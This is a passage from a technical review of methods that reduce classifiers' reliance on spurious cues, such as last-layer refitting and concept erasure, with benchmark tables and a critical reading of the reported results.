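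They also tested two text datasets. In MultiNLI, the classifier predicts whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "never". In CivilComments, it predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the cue is a mention of a group such as women or Muslims. The table compares DFR with Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training method, which needs group labels for every training example.

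| Dataset | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, unedited | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR uses far fewer group labels than Group DRO and does about as well on three of the four datasets. Its average accuracy falls because Kirichenko and colleagues weight each group in the average by its share of the training data, where the cue usually predicts the correct label.

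The details of the fit affect accuracy somewhat. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. A single random draw gave 85% on CelebA, and averaging three gave 88.6%. Retraining more of the network on the same small set lowered worst-group accuracy, to 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA for the last block of layers, and to 35.6% and 77.8% for all layers from scratch. The quality of the original classifier mattered less than one might expect. DFR raised the worst-group accuracy of one Waterbirds network, trained with stronger weight decay, from 24.1% to 88.0%.

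Pretraining explains much of the Waterbirds result. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the network from random weights, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. When they instead kept the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a new last layer, worst-group accuracy reached 88.7%. So the network already had most of the activations that distinguish the birds before it saw the skewed data. The pattern reversed on CelebA, where DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining and ImageNet activations alone gave 73.1%. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, which is probably why its network could learn about hair colour from scratch.

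### Backgrounds and textures on ImageNet

In a second group of experiments, Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ImageNet networks to make them rely less on backgrounds and texture, two cues known from earlier research.

The experiments on backgrounds used a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes and about 45,000 training images. Other researchers had already cut out the objects and pasted them onto random backgrounds. A last layer fitted to the original photographs classified 92% of objects correctly on a plain black background but only 86% on random ones. Refitting on the random-background images improved accuracy on both. A further test changed the background of each photograph in seven ways, including paintings and plain colours. The prediction stayed the same 87.5% of the time before the refit and 92.4% after it. On random-background images, the share of predictions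 that followed the background instead of the object fell from 14.8% to 11.2%. With so many refitting examples, the strength of the penalty on the squared weights was fixed rather than tuned. Labelled disambiguating data was therefore not needed for tuning, as it was on Waterbirds, but the refit itself still used tens of thousands of such images.

Refitting was less successful at reducing reliance on texture. The ordinary network's shape bias, the share of decisions that follow an object's shape when shape and texture conflict, was 21.4%. Refitting on Stylized ImageNet, a copy of the dataset repainted to remove the original textures, raised it to 34.0% but lowered ordinary ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on a mixture of both datasets gave a shape bias of 30.6% and an accuracy of 74.5%. A network trained entirely on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81.4%, so either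 the frozen layers represent shape poorly or a linear layer can't separate it well from texture. Kirichenko and colleagues concede that anyone who wants the highest shape bias should retrain the whole network.

### Comparison tables in 2026

DFR remains close to the top of recent comparisons on the two standard image datasets. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) list it at 92.9% on Waterbirds, the best figure in their main table, though a separate comparison of methods that generate extra images includes one at 93.0%. On CelebA, they list DFR at 88.3%, just behind Group DRO at 88.9%. On MetaShift, a small dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings, DFR is well behind Luo, Zhao and Liu's own method, at 72.8% against 79.1%.

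Luo and colleagues took these DFR figures for Waterbirds and CelebA from the original paper. When they ran DFR themselves for another experiment, they got 89.7% on Waterbirds and only 62.8% on CelebA. They attribute the low CelebA figure partly to their simpler setup, which had no absolute-value penalty and used a single random draw. That explanation seems insufficient, since Kirichenko and colleagues lost only two to four points on CelebA from either omission alone. The two omissions may do more damage together, or other settings may have differed. A casual implementation of DFR may therefore not reach 88% on CelebA.

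### Refitting with fewer group labels

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how balanced the refitting set needs to be. Starting from a balanced set, they replaced most of the examples from the worst groups with examples of the same class in which the cue agreed with the label. This kept the set's size and class balance the same. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images per group, and the version that kept 25% of the worst-group images had 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

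| Share of worst-group examples kept | 2.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 53.5% | 53.5% | 63.1% | 73.6% | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 61.1% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 78.2% | 83.7% | 87.0% |

The unedited networks scored 72.4% on Waterbirds and 44.1% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, refitting with very few disagreeing images is therefore considerably worse than not refitting. LaBonte and colleagues note that the sets below 20% contain fewer than ten such images, too few for consistent results. On CelebA, refitting on a set with only about two blond men raises the score by 17 points. The likely cause is that blond and dark-haired people are now equally common in the refitting data, since two photographs can hardly teach a classifier to ignore gender.

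Next they dropped the group labels and balanced only the classes, drawing equally often from each. Here and in the table below, they refit the last layer on half of the validation set.

| Last layer | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit, no balancing | None | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Refit, balanced classes | None | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
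| Adjusted on random examples | To choose settings | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| Adjusted on examples where two models disagree | To choose settings | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Refit, balanced groups | To balance the groups | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

(LaBonte and colleagues merge all the identity mentions in CivilComments into a single cue, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues evaluated sixteen overlapping groups, so the two sets of CivilComments results are not comparable.)

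The Waterbirds validation set is already split evenly by background, so balancing its classes also balances its groups. Class balancing therefore still depends on group labels, because they were used to build the dataset.

CelebA's validation set has no such advantage, and the 32-point gain there needs a different explanation. In an ideal fit, making the classes equally common adds the same constant to everybody's log-odds of being blond:

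$$\log\frac{P'(\text{blond}\mid h)}{P'(\text{dark}\mid h)} = \log\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h)}{P(\text{dark}\mid h)} + \log\frac{n_{\text{dark}}}{n_{\text{blond}}}$$

The validation set has 16,811 dark-haired and 3,056 blond people, so the constant is $\log 5.5$, about 1.7. The classifier becomes more likely to answer "blond" for both men and women, so it classifies more blond men correctly, even if it relies on gender exactly as much as before. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a classifier relies less on the cue. The classes in MultiNLI are already equally common, and balancing them changed nothing.

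### Selecting examples by disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues developed selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) to close the remaining gap. In its best version, they compare the finished network with a copy saved early in training and pick the 20, 100 or 500 held-out examples on which the two networks' probabilities differ most. Only these examples need class labels. The researchers then adjust the existing last layer on them, with balanced classes, instead of fitting a new one from scratch.

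A small linear model shows why such examples tend to come from the rare groups. Suppose that both networks compute the same intended feature $\phi_{\text{int}}$ and cue feature $\phi_{\text{cue}}$, and that each network's two weights have the same sum. If the weights on the cue are $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the difference between the two scores is

$$(\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,(\phi_{\text{cue}} - \phi_{\text{int}})$$

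The two features have the same sign and partly cancel where cue and label agree, but they have opposite signs where cue and label disagree, so the difference is larger there. This holds whichever network relies more on the cue, which is an advantage over picking the examples that one network gets wrong, since that method assumes the network's mistakes come from the cue. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell during training, so the early copy's mistakes did not identify the rare groups well. SELF reached only 65.8% using those mistakes, against 79.1% using disagreement.

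The contribution of the selection itself is less clear. The version of SELF that picks examples at random reached 80.2% on CelebA, 6.5 points above the class-balanced refit, although random examples contain no more blond men on average. Its results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, because LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to choose the learning rate and the number of examples for every version of SELF, while the class-balanced refit used fixed settings.

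Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps all the held-out examples but weights them unequally. The held-out set is a random part of the training data, and the network trains on the rest. If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct class of example $i$, its weight in the refit is

$$\omega_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

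Here $\beta_{y_i}$ is one divided by the number of held-out examples in that class. With $\gamma = 0$, AFR only balances the classes. A larger $\gamma$ shifts weight to examples where the network gives the correct class a low probability. Suppose that probability is 0.99 on typical images and 0.3 on images where the cue points to the wrong class. At $\gamma = 4$, each misleading image counts about 16 times as much as a typical one, so if 5% of the images are misleading, they get about 45% of the total weight. On ambiguous data, the extra weight would go to noisy examples, as with other methods that rely on the classifier's mistakes.

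### Why refitting works

LaBonte and colleagues split the training data at random, trained a network on 95% of it with balanced classes, and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, again with balanced classes. Worst-group accuracy was higher on three datasets than when the network trained on all the data, which seemed paradoxical because both parts were equally skewed. It rose from 60.2% to 77.9% on CivilComments, from 66.3% to 73.0% on CelebA and from 72.6% to 77.4% on Waterbirds, but fell from 67.4% to 63.0% on MultiNLI. They called this a "free lunch", since it required no group labels, and left the explanation to later work. According to their appendix, these are the best results from four ways of splitting the data. Picking the best split by worst-group accuracy would require group labels.

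Two of the same researchers returned to the puzzle in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025). Their first hypothesis had two parts. The first part was neural collapse, in which a network trained for long enough may give all the training examples of a class nearly identical activations. The common groups would dominate these activations, and the last layer would learn a biased rule from them. Held-out examples do not collapse, so a layer fitted to them could do better. The second part was that logistic regression without a penalty slowly approaches the boundary with the largest margin, which under some conditions also has the best worst-group accuracy.

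Neither part held up. Hill and colleagues measured collapse by

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_A \Sigma_R^{\dagger}\big)$$

where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_A$ describes the spread of activations within classes, and $\Sigma_R^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix that describes the spread between class averages. The value is zero when the classes have collapsed completely. Computing it exactly for the image networks would take about 150 GiB of memory, so they estimated the trace from products with random vectors. On all four datasets, the value dropped in the first few epochs and then levelled off well above zero, even when training continued for more than three times the usual number of steps. It was also of similar size on training and held-out data. As for the margin, the refitted layer was still far from the largest-margin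 solution after ten times the usual number of steps. The smallest margin in a group also predicted that group's test accuracy poorly, with correlations of about 0.28 on Waterbirds and close to zero on CivilComments.

Their second, simpler explanation is that refitting helps when the groups are better balanced in the refitting data than in the training data. To test this, they varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 independently in each set, keeping the amount of data fixed and the classes balanced. For a fair comparison, they trained the baseline network, which had no refit, on both sets. Refitting brought significant gains only when the refitting data had the higher ratio, and it did harm when that data had the lower ratio. Worst-group accuracy after a refit at a given ratio was close to that of a whole network trained at the same ratio, with a correlation above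 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

Most of the "free lunch" then seems to come from a weak baseline. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes in ordinary training by drawing more often from the rare class, which works badly for whole networks on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer avoids that instability, so it recovered roughly what a better balancing method would have achieved. This explains the five-point gain on Waterbirds less well, but that gain may just reflect noise and selection, since the baseline had a standard deviation of 3.2 points over three runs and the reported result was the best of four.

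Hill and colleagues also suggest that DFR probably sets an upper limit for any last-layer method that doesn't use group labels. There is already a small exception on MultiNLI, where SELF based on the early copy's mistakes reached 73.3%, against 70.8% for LaBonte and colleagues' group-balanced refit, although SELF used group labels to choose its settings. Hill and colleagues also found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI declines as the groups approach equal size, so equal groups are not always best.

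### Choosing the settings without group labels

Several of these methods fit the last layer without group labels but still use the labels to choose settings. Results from *Just Train Twice* (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, suggest how much accuracy can depend on having labels for that choice. JTT trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the training examples the first got wrong. It trains the whole network, not just the last layer, but its settings also have to be tuned. Luo and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 81.1% with group labels for validation and 40.6% without. The 40.6% is lower than the 44.6% they list for ordinary training.

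They took both numbers from other papers, 81.1% from the original JTT paper and 40.6% from *MaskTune*, a 2022 paper by Asgari and colleagues on a competing method. The two runs may therefore differ in more than the validation labels. The table also gives JTT the same average accuracy, 88.0%, in both rows, which is hard to believe when worst-group accuracy differs by 40 points. Another method, Learning from Failure, also has the same average in both rows, 85.1%, although its worst-group accuracy drops from 77.2% to 24.4%. Someone probably copied the averages from one row to the other. Even the tuned figure is uncertain, as LaBonte and colleagues list JTT at 75.6% on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 7.7 points. It is plausible that the validation labels help, but the 40-point gap is not a reliable measure of how much.

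Methods with less to tune may need fewer group labels. LaBonte and colleagues found that SELF kept most of its accuracy when they chose its settings with only 1% of the group-labelled validation data, which is six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA. Their class-balanced refit uses fixed settings, which makes it a cleaner test. It still depends indirectly on group labels, because those settings were standard values from earlier papers, some of which had tuned on the same benchmarks.

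Yang and colleagues proposed a different substitute in *Change is Hard* (2023): choosing the model with the best worst-*class* accuracy, which needs only ordinary labels. On CelebA this should help, since ordinary training leaves accuracy lower for the blond class as a whole, and a classifier that predicts "blond" more often also gets more blond men right. But worst-class accuracy is not very sensitive to accuracy on blond men, the group that matters. They make up 6% of the blond people in the validation set, so raising their accuracy from 45% to 85% would raise the accuracy of the class by only 2.4 points, and a slight loss among blond women would hide the improvement. With ambiguous data and symmetric classes, as in the Gaussian example, worst-class accuracy equals average accuracy and would select the classifier that relies on the cue.

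Luo and colleagues instead try to generate the missing balanced set. They group the training images of each class by visual similarity, using the activations of CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions. Then they finetune an image generator to associate each cluster with its own invented word, and generate equally many pictures for every cluster after merging near-duplicates. No one labels the cue. They refitted the last layer of ordinarily trained networks on these pictures, with three sizes of synthetic set:

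| Dataset | No refit | Smallest set | Middle set | Largest set | Real balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73.2% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 85.9% | 89.7% |
| CelebA | 44.6% | 80.2% | 82.6% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| MetaShift | 64.2% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 69.5% |

The results are encouraging, although the CelebA comparison is with the unusually weak DFR run mentioned earlier. They also vary by up to 11 points with the size of the set, and the obvious way to choose that size would be to use group labels. On Waterbirds, the method depends on minority images too. Luo and colleagues show two clusters, with 25 training images each, in which the bird does not match the background. Because they cluster each class separately, they would have had no cluster of waterbirds on land to reproduce if the training set had contained no such images.

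### Networks trained on ambiguous data

Some of Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments come closer to the fully ambiguous case. They removed all 240 disagreeing images from the Waterbirds training set, trained a network on the rest, and then refitted the last layer on a balanced set that included the removed images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9%. In a related experiment, a network trained on a fully ambiguous version scored 38.4% in its worst group on ordinary test images but 94% when the birds appeared on a plain grey background. On CivilComments, a network trained without the minority groups had a worst-group accuracy of 8.4%, and refitting the last layer raised it to 66.5%.

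These networks were all pretrained on broad data. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks from random weights on images made of two halves. The top half showed the cue, a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half showed the object to classify. When the cue always matched the object's class in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. After the last layer was refit on balanced data, the networks classified the bottom half well when the classes were 7 and 9 or coat and dress, but not when they were car and truck.

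In a control experiment, other networks were trained on the top halves alone, and their last layers were then refitted on the complete images. These networks reached 92.1% on coats and dresses and 61.4% on cars and trucks, about the same as the networks trained on both halves. In those two cases, a successful refit therefore doesn't show that the original training taught the network anything about the intended feature. The difference was clear only for the digits 7 and 9, where the networks trained on both halves reached 99% and the control about 92%. In a separate task with coloured digits, where colour always matched the label in training, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without that correlation.

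These experiments show that a frozen network can still contain enough information for the intended task after fully ambiguous training. Every refit used labelled disambiguating examples, so the experiments do not show how to find that information with ambiguous data alone. Hill and colleagues' lowest minority ratio was 0.05. LaBonte and colleagues used as few as about two blond men on CelebA and roughly one image per rare group on Waterbirds, where the refit did more harm than good.

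MetaShift is a partial exception. In its training images, cats appear with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes, so the surroundings always identify the animal. Luo and colleagues' full method, which also adds generated images to the training data, raised worst-group accuracy there from 64.2% to 79.1% without group labels. But the test images show the animals with shelves, which never appear in training. A shelf gives little help to a classifier that relies on surrounding objects, but it doesn't suggest the wrong animal either, as a bike behind a cat would.

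## Experiments on removing or editing named concepts

Refitting the last layer requires labelled examples on which the cue and label disagree, but nobody has to identify the cue. To edit a named concept, someone first names the cue, such as gender or the background, and the edit then acts on whatever part of the network tracks it. Naming the cue replaces searching for it, which is one of the three uses of an intended-behaviour test. In some experiments, people also used their own judgement to set the strength of the edit, with mixed success. To measure the result, every research team still needed labelled examples on which the cue and label disagree.

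### From a name to a direction

The usual route from a name to a direction goes through examples. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) build the direction for a concept such as "stripes" in four steps:

1. Collect 50 images that show stripes and 50 that don't.
2. Run them through the trained network and record the activations.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets.
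4. Take the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept direction.

The images can come from outside the task's training data. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took most of theirs from Broden, a collection of pictures annotated for objects, settings and textures, which gave them 170 concepts. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes both this method and a simpler one, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. For a concept that is either present or absent, this difference points in the same direction as the covariance $\Sigma_{XZ}$ that LEACE erases.

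An image-text model such as CLIP can provide a direction for a concept without labelled images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. The text encoder's vector for the word "stripes" can therefore serve as the direction for stripes among the image activations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their concept words from ConceptNet, a public database of relations such as "a cat has whiskers". They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as the "blue-whitish veil" that dermatologists look for in skin lesions.

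*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) points out that even a probe that predicts a concept very accurately doesn't show how to change the activations so that only the network's handling of that concept changes.

A hand-picked direction can also cover too little of the concept. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Null It Out*, the paper that introduced INLP, using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent one word. After they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "mother" and "father", a linear classifier could still separate male-associated from female-associated words with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions learned from labelled words, its accuracy was 54.4%. Removing 35 learned directions brought linear accuracy down to chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

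### Projecting out race and gender

Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP's repeated probing and projection to a classifier that predicts whether a tweet is happy or sad. The cue was race, as inferred from dialect. They kept the two races and the two sentiments equally common overall but varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. They ran INLP on the network's hidden layer, then refitted the last layer.

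They measured bias by the gap between the two races in true positive rate, which is the share of tweets with a given sentiment that the classifier labels correctly.

| Ratio | Accuracy, unedited | Accuracy, INLP | Gap, unedited | Gap, INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% | 75% | 19 points | 16 points |
| 0.6 | 78% | 74% | 29 points | 22 points |
| 0.7 | 81% | 66% | 38 points | 24 points |
| 0.8 | 84% | 67% | 45 points | 15 points |

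INLP shrinks the gap at every ratio, but accuracy drops by up to 17 points. Part of that drop is harmless, because the unedited classifier seems to gain accuracy by relying on race. Its accuracy rises with the ratio, which suggests that the test tweets are skewed in the same way as the training tweets. A classifier that ignored race should score about 76% at every ratio, as in the balanced case. At the two highest ratios, accuracy after INLP is nine or ten points below that, probably because INLP damages the intended feature.

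Ravfogel and colleagues chose the cue and created the skew themselves. In each round, they trained the race probe on tweets of a single, randomly chosen sentiment so that it could not simply learn sentiment. He and colleagues' within-class erasure has a similar aim and similar data requirements, because each sentiment must include tweets by people of both races. The number of rounds determines the strength of the edit, and more rounds narrow the gap but reduce accuracy.

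They then used INLP to remove gender on the full Bias in Bios dataset. Belrose and colleagues later tested LEACE on the same task. Both teams used activations from BERT, an early pretrained language model. The gap here is the root mean square, over all occupations, of the difference in true positive rate between men and women.

| Edit | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (Ravfogel and colleagues) | 80.9% | 18.4 points |
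| INLP, 300 probes | 75.2% | 9.5 points |
| None (Belrose and colleagues) | 79.3% | 19.8 points |
| LEACE, classifier not refitted | 77.3% | 8.4 points |
| LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 15.8 points |

LEACE gets a slightly smaller gap than INLP and loses much less accuracy. As He and colleagues note, LEACE removes at most one direction for a concept with two values, whereas INLP used 300 probes here. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) had already found that a single projection along the difference in averages protected word embeddings from a linear classifier about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed the rest of the space less.

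LEACE has no strength to tune, but the user must still choose whether to refit the classifier afterwards. Refitting raises accuracy by 0.8 points and nearly doubles the gap. A likely reason is that erasure equalises the average activations of men and women over the whole dataset, but not within each occupation. Ravfogel and colleagues made the same point about INLP, noting that gender may be unreadable across all the biographies and still readable among the nurses. Someone who looked only at accuracy would choose to refit. Measuring the effect on the gap requires biographies of men and women in the same occupation, labelled for both gender and occupation.

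### Deleting a concept's weight

A concept bottleneck is a classifier that first scores the input on a list of named concepts and then decides from those scores alone. Yuksekgonul and colleagues build one from an already trained network. If $h$ is the activation vector and $c_i$ the direction of concept $i$, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{\langle h, c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2}$$

They fit a linear classifier to these scores, using the original training labels and a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. A user then edits the classifier by setting the weight of an unwanted concept to zero for the affected class.

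The bottleneck can lose a lot of accuracy if its list of concepts is poor. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0% with the 170 image-based concepts and to 60.0% with 527 concepts taken from text. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore offer a hybrid version, which adds a second linear classifier on the full activations to capture what the concepts miss. The hybrid reached 68.0% with the image-based concepts.

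The researchers tested the edit on MetaShift, which groups photographs of an object by what else appears in them. They built ten scenarios, each with five classes. In one, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures of tables contained a cat instead. Because the researchers had built in the cue, they knew which concept to delete, and they deleted only that one. In a second version of the edit, they also scaled up the class's remaining positive weights to restore the total from before the deletion.

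A user study then tested editing by people who, unlike in the earlier experiments, did not know the cue. Thirty volunteers, all machine-learning practitioners or researchers, each edited classifiers in nine scenarios. In each scenario, they saw the names of the five classes, which one to improve, and the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for that class. Their instructions were to remove concepts that might hurt accuracy in the real world. They saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine scenarios. On average, they deleted 3.65 concepts per scenario, in about 34 seconds.

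The table gives the average test accuracy. Fine-tuning and greedy deletion serve as upper reference points because both use labelled images from the test setting. Greedy deletion repeatedly removes whichever of the ten concepts improves test accuracy most when removed, and stops when it has removed as many concepts as the volunteer did.

| Edit | Known cue, bottleneck | Known cue, hybrid | User study, bottleneck | User study, hybrid |
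|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 65.7% | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Delete the cue | 68.6% | 67.2% | | |
| Delete the cue and rescale | 75.0% | 71.3% | | |
| Delete random concepts | | | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Delete the volunteers' choices | | | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Greedy deletion | | | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Fine-tune | 85.9% | 86.1% | 82.4% | 85.6% |

Deleting a known cue did surprisingly little. In the plain bottleneck, deletion alone raised accuracy in five scenarios, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in two. (The ten individual results average 67.7%, slightly less than the 68.6% in the paper's summary.) Rescaling produced most of the gain. Scaling up a class's weights can also make the classifier choose that class more often, so some of the gain may be unrelated to the dog. A practitioner without test images could not have learned that rescaling mattered.

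All thirty volunteers improved the classifiers on average, and their choices recovered about 80% of the gain from greedy deletion. In the scenario where keyboards always appeared with cats, the hybrid's accuracy on keyboards rose from 52.0% to 78.8%. Accuracy on the other four classes fell only from about 82.5% to 81.7%, if the test classes are equally large.

In this study, the volunteers used their own judgement for two of the test's three tasks, finding the cue and deciding how much to delete. Finding the cue was made easier because the screen showed which class had a problem. A cat is also easy to recognise as a spurious cue in a list of reasons for classifying something as a keyboard.

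The volunteers' results varied. For couches photographed with cats, they raised the plain bottleneck's accuracy from 68.0% to 75.1%, while greedy deletion reached 88.2%. For paintings photographed with lamps, their edits left the hybrid's accuracy unchanged at 64.0%. Only eight of the thirty volunteers improved the classifier in every scenario. Without labelled test images, a volunteer could not have known that the keyboard and painting edits differed in their effect on accuracy.

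### Removing attention heads from CLIP

A third kind of edit switches off the parts of the network that carry the concept. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, applied it to CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer. Such an encoder cuts the picture into patches and processes them in layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which are small units that gather information from across the patches and add their output to a running total. The final image vector is therefore a sum:

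$$M(I) = \sum_{l,h} c^{\,l,h}(I) + \text{other terms}$$

where $c^{\,l,h}(I)$ is the direct contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$. Nearly all of the direct effect comes from the attention heads in the last four layers. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the other main components, the MLP blocks, with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell by only one to three points.

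Every contribution lies in the same space as CLIP's text vectors, so sentences can describe it. Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm, TextSpan, works as follows:

1. Run the head on many images and record its outputs.
2. From a pool of 3,498 sentences, most of them written by ChatGPT, pick the one along whose direction the outputs vary most.
3. Subtract that direction from the outputs and from the remaining sentences.
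4. Repeat until the list is long enough, for example 60 sentences.

Some lists have an obvious theme. For one head, the top entries were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval. For another, they were an urban park, a cosy home interior and a subway station.

The Waterbirds classifier compares the image vector with the text vectors for the two class names and picks the closer one. It was not trained on the skewed training set, so its reliance on the background must come from CLIP's original training on captioned images. The researchers knew the cue from the dataset's design. They read the sentence lists, labelled each head's role by hand, and replaced the contribution of every head labelled as geographical or image location with that head's average. As a control, they switched off ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result.

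| Model | Worst group, unedited | Worst group, best random control | Worst group, location heads off | Background effect, unedited | Background effect, location heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (smallest) | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% | 36.6 points | 17.9 points |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% | 37.0 points | 18.2 points |
| ViT-H (largest) | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 29.0 points | 14.6 points |

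The last two columns, calculated from the paper's results for each group, give the accuracy on birds in front of the matching background minus the accuracy on birds in front of the other background, averaged over the two kinds of bird. By this measure, the edit halved the influence of the background in all three models. Worst-group accuracy rose far less evenly, by 12, 25 and 6 points. The largest model often mistook waterbirds for landbirds whatever the background, and before the edit it correctly classified only 69.8% of the waterbirds on water. There was no reason to expect that removing location heads would fix this. As with class balancing on CelebA, worst-group accuracy is an imperfect measure of how much a classifier relies on the cue.

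Gandelsman and colleagues completely switched off every head labelled by hand as a location head, so the labels determined the strength of the edit. They describe no tuning on labelled Waterbirds images. Half of the background's effect remained, possibly because they removed only the heads' direct contributions, and information about the background can also reach the output through later heads. Another possible reason is that some heads have several functions. For example, the top sentences for one head in ViT-L mention dogs, toddlers and a waterfront. Switching it off might remove part of the cue and part of the information about animals, and the sentences don't show which loss would be larger.

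*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts the attention heads that matter on Waterbirds into those that represent the bird, those that represent the background and those that represent both. Most heads in the first category mainly represent species. The heads that represent both are the difficult cases, and someone still has to decide what to do with them.

### Cues spread over many coordinates

If a network stored the background in a few coordinates of its activation vector, one could simply delete those. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, tried this on Waterbirds with unusually complete knowledge of the cue. They had a mask for each training image that showed which pixels belonged to the bird. For each coordinate $i$ they calculated

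$$s_i = \text{average over images of}\;\big(\text{mean } |a_i| \text{ on the bird} - \text{mean } |a_i| \text{ on the background}\big)$$

where $a_i$ measures how strongly each pixel influences the coordinate. They kept the $N$ coordinates with the highest $s_i$ and fitted a linear classifier to them. The activations came from three pretrained networks: a ResNet-50, a RegNetY and DINOv2, which its developers trained without labels.

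To check whether the cue lined up with single coordinates, they repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the activations. A rotation loses no information but mixes the coordinates. If the cue had no special relation to the original coordinates, the rotation should make no difference.

| Worst-group accuracy | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
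| Bird-related coordinates only | 67.7% | 88.0% | 88.6% |
| The same after a random rotation | 55.8% | 85.6% | 89.2% |
| Autoencoder, label part | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| Autoencoder, label part, 20 main directions | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| All coordinates, fitted to balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

(The number of coordinates kept differs between networks and, for the ResNet-50, also between the original and rotated versions.)

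In the ResNet-50 and the RegNetY, the cue is partly aligned with single coordinates, so deleting some of those coordinates helps. Even then, the ResNet-50 remains 15 points short of a classifier fitted to balanced backgrounds. DINOv2 shows no sign of this alignment, and deleting coordinates does not help.

As a remedy, Darbinyan and colleagues looked for a linear transformation that would separate the two features. They trained an autoencoder whose linear encoder splits the activations $z$ into three parts: $z_y$, which has to predict the label $y$; $z_c$, which has to predict the background $c$; and $z_n$ for everything else. The loss is

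$$L = \mathrm{CE}(\hat y, y) + \mathrm{CE}(\hat c, c) + 10\,\lVert \hat z - z\rVert + 50\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z_y, z_c)$$

The first two terms are the usual classification losses, the third penalises poor reconstruction, and the HSIC term penalises statistical dependence between $z_y$ and $z_c$. A linear classifier then uses only $z_y$, or only the 20 directions in which $z_y$ varies most. This raised worst-group accuracy by 21 points on the ResNet-50 and by five to seven points on the others.

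The remedy needs group labels because bird and background are correlated in the original training set, so their representations should not be forced to be independent there. Darbinyan and colleagues therefore repeated images from the small groups until all four groups were equally common. On fully ambiguous data, the loss would impose conflicting requirements, because $z_y$ and $z_c$ would have to predict the same label while being independent of each other.

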